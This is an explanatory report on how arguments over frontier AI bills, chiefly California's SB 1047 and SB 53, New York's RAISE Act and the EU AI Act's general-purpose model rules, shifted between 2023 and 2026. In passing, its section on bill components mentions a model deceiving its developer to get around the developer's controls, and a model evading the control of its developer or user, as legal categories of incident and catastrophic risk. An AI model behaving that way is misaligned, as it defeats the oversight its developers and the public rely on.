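# How arguments about frontier AI bills changed from one legislative fight to the next, 2023 to 2026

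## What frontier AI bills require and who argues over them

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that places duties on the companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Legislators usually identify these models by the amount of computing used to train them. They aim to prevent very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack without human direction. Hiring software, political deepfakes and most other uses of AI fall under different bills.

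The fights over frontier bills began in 2023, when the European Union was adding rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act and President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the compute threshold that most American bills have since adopted. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a much narrower successor, SB 53, and New York enacted the RAISE Act. By mid-2026 Illinois, Massachusetts and Michigan had similar bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and found that the most demanding proposals failed, while those that matched what companies already did became law.

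### The parts of a bill

Most bills define whom they cover with a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training. SB 53 applies above 10^26 operations, while the EU's heavier duties start at 10^25. The research group Epoch AI estimated that three models were above the higher threshold and about fifteen more were between the two, according to figures CSIS cites for May 2026. Compute is only a proxy for danger, and a model trained with less of it can turn out to be very capable. Many bills add a second test based on money. SB 1047 used the cost of training, while SB 53 uses the developer's revenue and reserves its main duties for a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

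The central duty in the recent bills is the safety framework, a document in which the developer describes how it assesses and reduces severe risks. The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the trained parameters, which are enough for a thief to run the model) and the risks of models that a company uses only in-house. The law sets no standard for how well the framework must address these subjects. A developer writes and publishes its own rules and is then legally required to follow them. It can loosen them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments.

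Frontier AI bills set deadlines for reporting safety incidents. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in imminent danger. New York's legislature at first chose 72 hours. Three of SB 53's four kinds of incident require that someone has already been harmed. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

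Whistleblower protection bars retaliation against employees who report dangers or violations. SB 53 limits this protection to staff whose work concerns critical safety risks, and leaves out contractors. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks the models or the company's compliance with its own framework. The audit requirement has been the least stable component. Legislators in both California and New York wrote some version of it into a bill and then removed it, while the Illinois bill keeps it.

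Penalties come in two sorts, which are often confused. One is liability for harm, where the developer pays after its model has contributed to a disaster. The other is pre-harm enforcement, where the state can act over inadequate precautions or a missing report even if nobody has been hurt. SB 53 uses pre-harm enforcement, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 1047 went further on developers' liability, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists among the controversial provisions that the 2025 bills omitted. SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut down their models and, in some circumstances, derivative models (copies or modified versions). This requirement soon became known as the "kill switch", and none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes one.

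Preemption determines which government makes the rules by letting a higher level of government displace the laws of a lower one. SB 53 preempts city and county rules on frontier models, and a federal statute could in turn preempt SB 53.

### Catastrophic risk, worked through

Nearly all of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, or evading the control of its developer or user.

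If a model gives expert help with a nerve agent and one release badly injures 60 people, that meets the definition even if nobody dies. Twelve unconnected thefts by a model of $100 million each would not meet it, because no single incident comes near the threshold, even though the total is $1.2 billion. The law also excludes information that people could get elsewhere without a foundation model, so a recipe that the model repeats from a public source in much the same form doesn't count. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that a stock market crash doesn't count either, because lost share value is not property damage for this purpose. Because the definition is about risk, the paperwork is due before any such event.

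The harm thresholds in these bills have changed. A July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still put SB 53's threshold at 100 people, and one part of SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" started at $500 million in damage. European rules are far broader, since a "serious incident" can be one person's death, a violation of fundamental rights or serious environmental harm.

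### Who takes part

Few companies can afford to train frontier models, so OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta appear in every debate over these bills. Regulation could make them spend more, disclose more and move more slowly. They could also benefit, since a legal minimum stops rivals from undercutting them by skimping on safety, and a single national rule would be cheaper to follow than many state ones. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

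Venture investors hold stakes in many young companies, which often build on models that others have trained. A rule that makes those models scarcer or more expensive hurts an investor's whole portfolio. Andreessen Horowitz has been the most prominent of these investors, partly through groups it backs, such as the American Innovators Network. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes the network's lobbying contracts and advertising. Trade associations such as TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce represent many members, so a company can oppose a bill through them without signing anything itself.

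Open-source developers publish model weights for anyone to download, run and modify. They can't recall a model after releasing it, so duties that cover derivative models burden them most. Open-source developers, and the researchers and small firms that use their work, could also lose access to the best open models if large developers stop releasing them.

Safety groups, on the other side, want enforceable commitments and early warning of danger. SB 53's official sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, and unions and parents' organisations joined them. These groups also have interests of their own, because a win builds their standing with legislators and funders. CSIS notes that some of the organisations active in both Brussels and the American states drew on the same philanthropic money.

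Academics appear on every side. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a panel of experts, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) set out the transparency-first approach that SB 53 follows. University researchers also have a stake in these bills. SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster, housed within the University of California if possible, and the university is listed as a supporter of the bill.

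State legislators can use these bills to set a standard that others copy, while a governor has to keep working with the local industry afterwards. The Trump administration has mostly wanted a light federal standard that overrides state laws. But the White House briefly considered government review of models before release after April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities.

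### Positions, and what a letter proves

An organisation can tell a legislative committee that it supports a bill, opposes it or takes a conditional position. "Support if amended" means that the group will back the bill once certain changes are made, and "oppose unless amended" means that it will fight the bill until they are. The two positions can be close, but California committees record them differently. Under the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026), staff list "oppose unless amended" as opposition and do not list "support if amended". The Senate Elections & Constitutional Amendments Committee's *Policy on Support and Opposition Letters* omits both. The Assembly committee that handled SB 53 gave "oppose unless amended" a separate heading. A group with a conditional position can therefore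 appear as an opponent, under a separate heading or not at all, depending on the committee.

Counts of supporters and opponents need similar care. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* put the opponents of SB 1047 at more than 150 organisations and individuals, over three times the number of supporters. That gap partly reflects which side organised better. The list of SB 53's supporters has separate entries for Encode, Encode Justice and Encode AI Corporation. Lists also become outdated, because committees assume that an old position stands until a new letter arrives. SB 53's final amendments were printed only days before its last Assembly committee hearing, leaving little time for new letters.

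The letters are good evidence of what an organisation was willing to argue in public on a given date, but poor evidence of its motives. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued that the bill would write into law what it and other frontier companies already did, and would create "a level playing field". A company that sincerely feared a race to the bottom would write that, but so would one that had already paid for its safety programme and wanted its rivals to bear the same cost. The two motives can't be told apart from the text, but for most purposes they don't need to be, since an argument can be sound whatever the motive.

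### The recurring arguments

Seven arguments do most of the work in these fights.

- Speculative risk: the harms that the bill targets are too hypothetical to justify legislation, and legislators should wait for evidence or deal with harms already visible.
- Innovation flight: the bill will push companies, talent, investment or product releases to another state or country.
- Patchwork: companies cannot work under many differing state laws, so only the federal government should regulate.
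- Burden on startups: compliance costs a giant little and a small firm a great deal, so the rule will thin out competition.
- Harm to open source: developers who publish weights cannot control what others do with them, and if the law holds them responsible they will stop publishing.
- Regulatory capture: large companies favour the rule because it burdens their smaller rivals.
- Regulate uses, not models: a model is a general-purpose tool, and the law should govern what people do with it.

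People were making most of these arguments before there was an American bill to oppose. At a Senate hearing in 2023, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for rules on specific uses, "not regulating the technology itself", and OpenAI's Sam Altman urged senators to spare smaller companies, researchers and open-source models. A year later, KQED reported, opponents of SB 1047 warned in open letters that the bill threatened "the vibrancy of California's technology economy".

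Innovation flight is a prediction, and the claims about startups and open source are mostly predictions too, so time can test them. "Regulate uses, not models" is closer to a principle. It depends on whether a law against misuse can still do any good once many people have a model capable of mass harm, and counting departing companies won't settle that. The patchwork argument is about who should regulate, not whether anyone should, so supporters of a bill can also hold it. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic conceded that federal rules would be better than a patchwork, but backed the state bill because Washington was slow to act.

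An accusation of regulatory capture does not by itself reveal whether the accuser supports or opposes a frontier AI bill. The argument usually draws on the economist George Stigler, who held that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation and has it run for its own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies this idea to AI and warns that hasty lawmakers may invite capture, which is how opponents of frontier bills use the argument. Many scholars of AI policy fear nearly the reverse. In the 17 expert interviews conducted for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the main worry was that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with lopsided goals. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of that influence in 15 of the interviews.

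### Three ways a debate can shift

An argument may fade between one bill and the next because the speaker has changed position, as when an organisation that opposed one bill endorses its successor. It may also fade because the speaker holds the same position but offers a new reason or new evidence under the same heading, or because the bill has changed and the argument no longer applies.

In their letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association objected that the bill's revenue threshold exempted small developers of dangerous models. They described this as consistent with their stance on SB 1047, and Newsom's veto message on that bill had made a similar point about small models. But they now used the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable R1 model came out in January 2025, after the SB 1047 fight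 was over. Amendments had just raised the SB 53 threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which committee staff said was meant to address opposition concerns. Raising the threshold to protect startups also exempts more small developers whose models could be dangerous, so a legislator can't satisfy both complaints with the same number.

When an argument changes because the bill changed, the shift is the easiest kind to mistake for persuasion. Opponents of the kill switch didn't need to repeat their case in 2025 because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act had one, but they hadn't conceded anything. Telling such cases apart requires the date of each letter and the text of the bill on that date.

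### What studies of AI policy talk have measured

Researchers have begun to study this talk systematically, though mostly outside the fights over frontier bills. The closest study is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, grouped their statements (passages of one to six lines) into themes, and identified three understandings that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI carries American values and must stay ahead of China's. Senators tended to drop the witnesses' qualifications. For example, Altman said that current systems could not yet help cure cancer, but Senator Richard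 Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses.

Leach also points to a contradiction that matters for the innovation-flight argument. Witnesses described AI as unstoppable, yet so fragile that a heavy rule would stall it. Both claims could be true if such a rule drove AI development out of California without stopping it worldwide, but then the argument is about where AI is developed, rather than whether it advances. Leach illustrates the themes with quotations but does not count how often each appears, so the study does not show how common each one was or whether it became more common between the first hearing and the last. Leach also gives two totals for the witnesses, 21 in the description of the method and 16 where ten of them are counted as industry.

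For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests for comment about AI. They kept 2,664 after removing very short submissions, form letters and the like, and used a language model to extract every source the commenters cited. At equal comment length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Self-citation was common among all types of commenter, but 38 of 779 commenters accounted for 55 percent of it.

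If companies were swamping regulators with technical literature, we would expect different figures, and Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone let industry capture an agency that way. They also see a conflict between industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking" and how little evidence businesses cite. That criticism seems to me hasty if applied to frontier developers.

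The business category includes companies of every kind, and a firm describing its own systems may know things that citations wouldn't show. The study also doesn't record why commenters cited a source, so one they quoted to rebut counts the same as one they relied on.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines the worldviews behind the arguments through one text for each of three camps: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could exterminate humanity; the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms to marginalised people. The paper compares their visions of the future, social values, views of science and how much they leave to human choice. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three present the future as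 fixed unless people adopt the author's remedy. The comparison helps explain why the camps talk past each other, but three texts are a small sample, and the paper leaves open how such ideas reach policymakers.

Other researchers study the text of bills and the votes on them rather than the public debate. The ACLU's *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) compared bills with model bills drafted by outside groups, and found far fewer that resembled the software company Workday's model bill in 2025 than in 2024. *Investigating the Politics and Content of US State Artificial Intelligence Legislation* uses legislators' roll-call votes.

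None of these studies follows the same organisations from one frontier bill to the next, or matches their arguments to the version of the bill they were addressing, so readers can't tell whether an organisation changed its mind or was responding to a changed bill. The letters themselves are also hard to get, because the public often sees only those that senders post and the extracts that committee staff choose to print. A California bill, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 2063*, would put every letter submitted through the legislature's portal online, but only for bills introduced from the 2027–28 session onwards.

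## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 2023

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it modelled the law on product safety rules. The draft sorted AI systems by their purpose, banned a few uses and put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so it fitted this scheme badly. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the problem hard to ignore. Over the next year the European Parliament, the member states and the companies fought over whether a model's developer should have duties of its own, regardless of how customers used the model.

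### OpenAI's call for licences

In May 2023 OpenAI seemed to want more regulation than Europe was offering. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Sam Altman asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", with internal and external testing before release. He said more bluntly in person that he would form an agency that licensed any effort above a certain scale and could take the licence away. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* treats this proposal as the centrepiece of his appearance. Licensing is about the strongest way to enforce rules before harm occurs, since a company without a licence can't release its model at all.

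Six days later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two colleagues proposed an international authority, similar to the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect and audit the most powerful projects. But they excluded companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold", and described the risks of existing systems as comparable to those of other internet technologies.

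In Brussels the argument was about existing systems. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) published a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It asked officials to drop an amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work, and the Parliament's June 2023 text did not include the amendment. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. It is hard to say how much OpenAI influenced the result, because Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the burden on whoever applies a model to a high-risk use.

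Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, thought OpenAI was asking for regulation while refusing to accept its own safety practices as a legal minimum. The two positions are technically compatible, since OpenAI wanted licences for future systems and no high-risk label for current ones. It also wrote the white paper before ChatGPT existed. But on this reading, the licensing offer would have required much less of OpenAI than it seemed to in the Senate, because the terms OpenAI published that month would not have covered anything it was selling.

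Altman then made the first prominent argument that frontier rules would drive innovation elsewhere. At University College London on 24 May, he said OpenAI would try to comply with the Act, "and if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He again objected to the high-risk label. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that Europe's rules "cannot be bargained". By 26 May, Altman was saying OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). The Decoder (2023) remarked that OpenAI was never going to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google. Altman had warned that OpenAI might be unable to comply, not that compliance would be expensive, but the incident shows that a company can make such a warning with little harm to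 itself.

OpenAI's enthusiasm for licensing did not last. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman asked the Senate in May 2025 for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". In June 2026 the company proposed a federal framework with an outside evaluator. That evaluator cannot block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out, whereas the agency Altman described in 2023 could have.

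### The Parliament's text and the executives' letter

The Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). The new Article 28b in the European Parliament's text covered "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models. Before releasing one, a developer had to:

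- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, for example with the help of independent experts
- check its training data for bias and suitability
- test the model for safety, predictability and cybersecurity throughout its life
- measure and limit energy use
- write extensive technical documentation and keep it for ten years
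- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models also had to guard against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The article had no compute threshold, and it applied to models under open-source licences too.

Two weeks later more than 150 executives, including the heads of Siemens, Renault and Airbus, published an open letter titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They warned that the Parliament's text "could lead to highly innovative companies moving their activities abroad" and investors withdrawing their money, but they gave no figures and named no company that planned to leave. They also made a mild form of the speculative-risk argument, writing that because "we know very little about the real risks", the law should state broad principles and leave the details to an expert body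 in dialogue with business.

But the executives also said that safety testing before new models are introduced "must be enforced". They objected instead to detailed rules in statute and the liability attached to them.

The replies concerned who would bear the cost of compliance. Georg Ringe, a law professor at the University of Hamburg, told Fortune (2023) that companies like Google had "an armada of lawyers" and that startups would suffer most. Francine Bennett of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the ethics of AI, answered that without the Act, companies further down the chain would carry the whole compliance burden, which was more likely to stifle innovation. Her point is strong because a startup selling a hiring tool has to satisfy the high-risk rules whether or not the developer of the underlying model has any duties, and it can't easily inspect a model it only rents. Most European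 startups built on other companies' models in this way, so a rule that burdened Mistral could still help many other small firms.

### The open-source coalition

In July 2023 GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future published a joint paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They accepted that AI needs regulation and that openness alone does not make it safe, but objected that Article 28b assumed a developer with a legal department and its own data centre. The biggest obstacle was the required quality management system, which needs a defined final product and dedicated staff. Volunteers training on borrowed computers also can't measure energy use accurately, because only the machines' owner can. It was also unclear who would keep records for ten years in a group that might never become a legal entity. EleutherAI itself had been an informal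 group of volunteers for nearly three years.

The Parliament had tried to protect open source mainly in the recitals, the explanatory passages that precede a European law's binding articles. One of those articles excluded foundation models from the open-source exemption. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* identified the same mismatch between the recitals and the articles.

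As a remedy, the coalition proposed two tiers of duties. All foundation models would have baseline duties on risk assessment, data governance and documentation, and would also be subject to the generative-AI rules. The heavier duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or that passed a threshold set by a new AI Office. The paper criticises the clause on independent experts as potentially costly but keeps it in the baseline.

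Microsoft (2023) made a very similar request in September, and the phrases "one-size-fits-all approach" and "insurmountable barriers" appear in both documents. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the overlap is not surprising. The overlap doesn't discredit the coalition's objections, which are concrete and easy to check. But Microsoft also asked for "appropriate" rather than "extensive" documentation and for protection of trade secrets, which would mostly have helped developers of closed models.

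### France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023, with the negotiations nearly over, the French, German and Italian governments circulated a paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents describing a model's capabilities and limits, and would face no sanctions at first. The governments argued that the risk lay in applications of AI and not in the technology itself. Microsoft and Google had been making the same "regulate uses, not models" argument, but these were three of the EU's largest member states, with enough weight in the Council to endanger the whole Act.

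Two startups help explain why. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, released open-weight models, and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg was Germany's best-known developer of language models. Both governments hoped for a domestic rival to the American companies. President Emmanuel Macron lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024). All three of Mistral's founders had signed the executives' letter in June. Cédric O, a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, had signed it too, though the list of signatories identifies him only as France's former minister for digital affairs.

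Small companies wanted the rule removed, which would also have freed OpenAI and Google from it, so the usual regulatory-capture argument doesn't fit this episode.

Safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute wanted to keep binding duties on developers. *A law for foundation models*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, explains the reasoning for that position most clearly. Product safety law depends on a product's intended purpose, but a foundation model has countless purposes, many of which nobody foresaw during development. A law confined to listed uses would therefore keep missing new ones. This is a good answer to the claim that governing applications is enough, though it does not settle how heavy the duties should be.

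### The settlement

Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The final Act sets duties for providers of all general-purpose models and further duties for providers of models with "systemic risk".

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, and information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy, and a public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
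| Model evaluation, reduction of systemic risks, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10^25 operations. CSIS notes that a developer can contest the presumption and that the Commission can designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. To qualify for the open-source exemption, a model must have a licence that allows anyone to use, modify and distribute it, and its weights and information on its architecture and use must be public. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* warns are "not exempt from any of their obligations".

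Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the Act's threshold of 10^25. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data would take about 3.6 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and publishing its weights would not exempt its developer from any of the obligations.

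Citing a podcast, Chun and colleagues report that the threshold was a compromise between the Parliament and the Commission, which had pressed for 10^24 and 10^26. The lower figure would have placed the full set of duties on the smaller model in the example, while the higher one would have left GPT-4 below the threshold, since Epoch AI estimates that it took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

The Parliament won on principle, because developers now have binding duties regardless of how others use their models. It gave up most of Article 28b for models below the threshold, including risk assessment. The three governments got their codes, but as a way to comply with the law rather than a replacement for it. Mistral's 2023 models were far below the threshold.

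The open-source coalition arguably got more than it had asked for. It had offered to accept documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model. The Act requires neither from open developers whose models fall below the threshold, though it gives them no relief for models above it.

OpenAI avoided the high-risk label for its models as such, but failed to keep current systems out of the heavier tier. The Act still doesn't require a license. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, but doesn't need its approval to release the model. In that respect the law was milder than what Altman had requested from the Senate, although opponents of SB 1047 soon cited Europe as a warning.

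### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted over nearly a year and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies can choose to sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance some other way.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and its core is the safety framework that American bills also require. The chapter covers some harms that those bills leave out, such as large-scale manipulation. CSIS points out that the Act does not mandate outside evaluation, but the code asks signatories to use independent evaluators in many cases.

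OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code, though Google complained that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter, calling the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Fewer leading American developers rejected the part of the code closest to a frontier AI bill than any other part. That is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because most of them already had safety frameworks and the Act would have bound them anyway.

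Mistral's position had changed less than its signature suggests. That same month, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and the heads of Airbus, ASML and dozens of other European companies asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission refused, and the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025.

In November the Commission proposed a delay after all. Its "digital omnibus" would postpone the duties on high-risk uses by up to 16 months but leave the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission can enforce the model rules from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

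## SB 1047 in California, 2024: companies and investors

Two months after European negotiators settled the AI Act, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Unlike the European law, his bill was meant to cover only the very largest models and only catastrophic harms. He kept amending it until mid-August 2024, partly in response to companies, so some of the best-known criticisms concern wording that was no longer in the bill when legislators voted.

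### The bill as introduced and as passed

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). That version had no cost threshold and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any other model likely to perform about as well. Before training, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties.

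A developer who could do this would certify it under penalty of perjury and be exempt from most of the other duties. Other developers would have to secure the model, write a safety and security protocol, be able to shut the model down, and hold off training if an unreasonable risk remained. The certificates would go to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, the Division would also write safety standards, accredit outside assessors and advise the attorney general on violations.

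By June the bill included a $100 million threshold. In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed removing the exemption for models that developers judged safe and adding third-party audits from 2028.

In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, meaning that it trained the model further on new data, took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. A developer had to:

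- before training, protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions where necessary
- before release, assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place
- take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it
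- from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year
- send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance signed by a senior officer, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

SB 1047 would have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to cut that customer off.

The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could collect these penalties only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction even if no one had been hurt.

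### The August amendments

Much of this final wording dates from 15 August, when the bill passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes and usually gives the complaint behind each one. It is a partisan source, since Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, but it closely matches the final text.

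| Before | After | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties possible without any harm | Penalties only for harm or imminent threat | The state would be enforcing too early |
| Certificates under penalty of perjury | Ordinary statements of compliance | Founders could face criminal charges |
| Frontier Model Division | An existing body, the Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board | Too much new bureaucracy |
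| "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care", with a list of relevant factors | Nobody can foresee every harm |
| Fine-tuning threshold in operations only | Permanent $10 million minimum added | Small developers of open models could acquire duties |
| Specific tests described before training | Tests recorded before release | Developers design tests as they go |
| Uniform public price lists | Removed | Unintended effects on startups and large companies |
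| Contractors run their own whistleblower schemes | Contractors may use the developer's scheme | Too heavy a burden on contractors |
| Unclear responsibility for modified models | Only harm that the developer's model caused or materially enabled | Developers would answer for what strangers did |

Some changes were concessions, but others made the bill stricter. The bill had previously required developers to send their full protocols and audit reports to the Division, and now it also required them to publish redacted versions. Auditors became subject to binding state rules and to penalties for lying. The final text also started the audits two years earlier than the June version.

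### Andreessen Horowitz's letter

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, wrote to Wiener on 2 August, thirteen days before these amendments. It was already running a public campaign against the bill. *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, published by Transformer, describes a website where the firm gave Californians a form letter opposing it. Wiener had answered the campaign a month earlier in a long public letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and the firm's August letter was a reply to him.

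Wiener had said that the $100 million threshold kept startups out. The firm called the threshold "largely meaningless", since many AI startups had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold applied to the cost of computing for one model, so a startup with $150 million would have to spend two thirds of it on a single training run to reach the threshold. The firm also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would come under the law. But the duties fell on developers, and a startup became one only by training a covered model or fine-tuning one on a very large scale. The firm was right that the fine-tuning test had no cost threshold, and the August amendments added one.

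The firm predicted that the thresholds would soon cover many startups, because the computing used in training was growing about fourfold each year. It compared the bill to the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a phone. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. By Wiener's account, no publicly released model had yet reached 10^26. The comparison with export controls doesn't work either, because those controls were based only on operations, while SB 1047 also had a cost threshold, which rose with inflation and which state officials could not change. As computing got cheaper, the cost of training a model of any given size would eventually have fallen below that threshold, and the law would no longer have covered it.

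In response to the bill's perjury clause, Y Combinator, a startup incubator, wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Wiener was right to call this categorically false, since perjury means knowingly lying under oath. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that because executives would have to swear to estimates of risk, their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the documents less useful. That is plausible, and the firm cited research that found a similar problem in financial disclosures. The amendments removed the clause two weeks later.

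Wiener overstated his case on liability. He wrote that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer, and that SB 1047 added only a narrow power for the attorney general to sue after a catastrophe. Andreessen Horowitz correctly replied that the bill created fines and shutdown orders that went beyond existing injury law. Before the amendments, the state could seek those fines without showing harm. But the firm's account of existing law was incomplete, because it said that contracts between developers and users usually bar negligence claims for purely economic loss and did not address people without such contracts, such as the victims of a biological attack.

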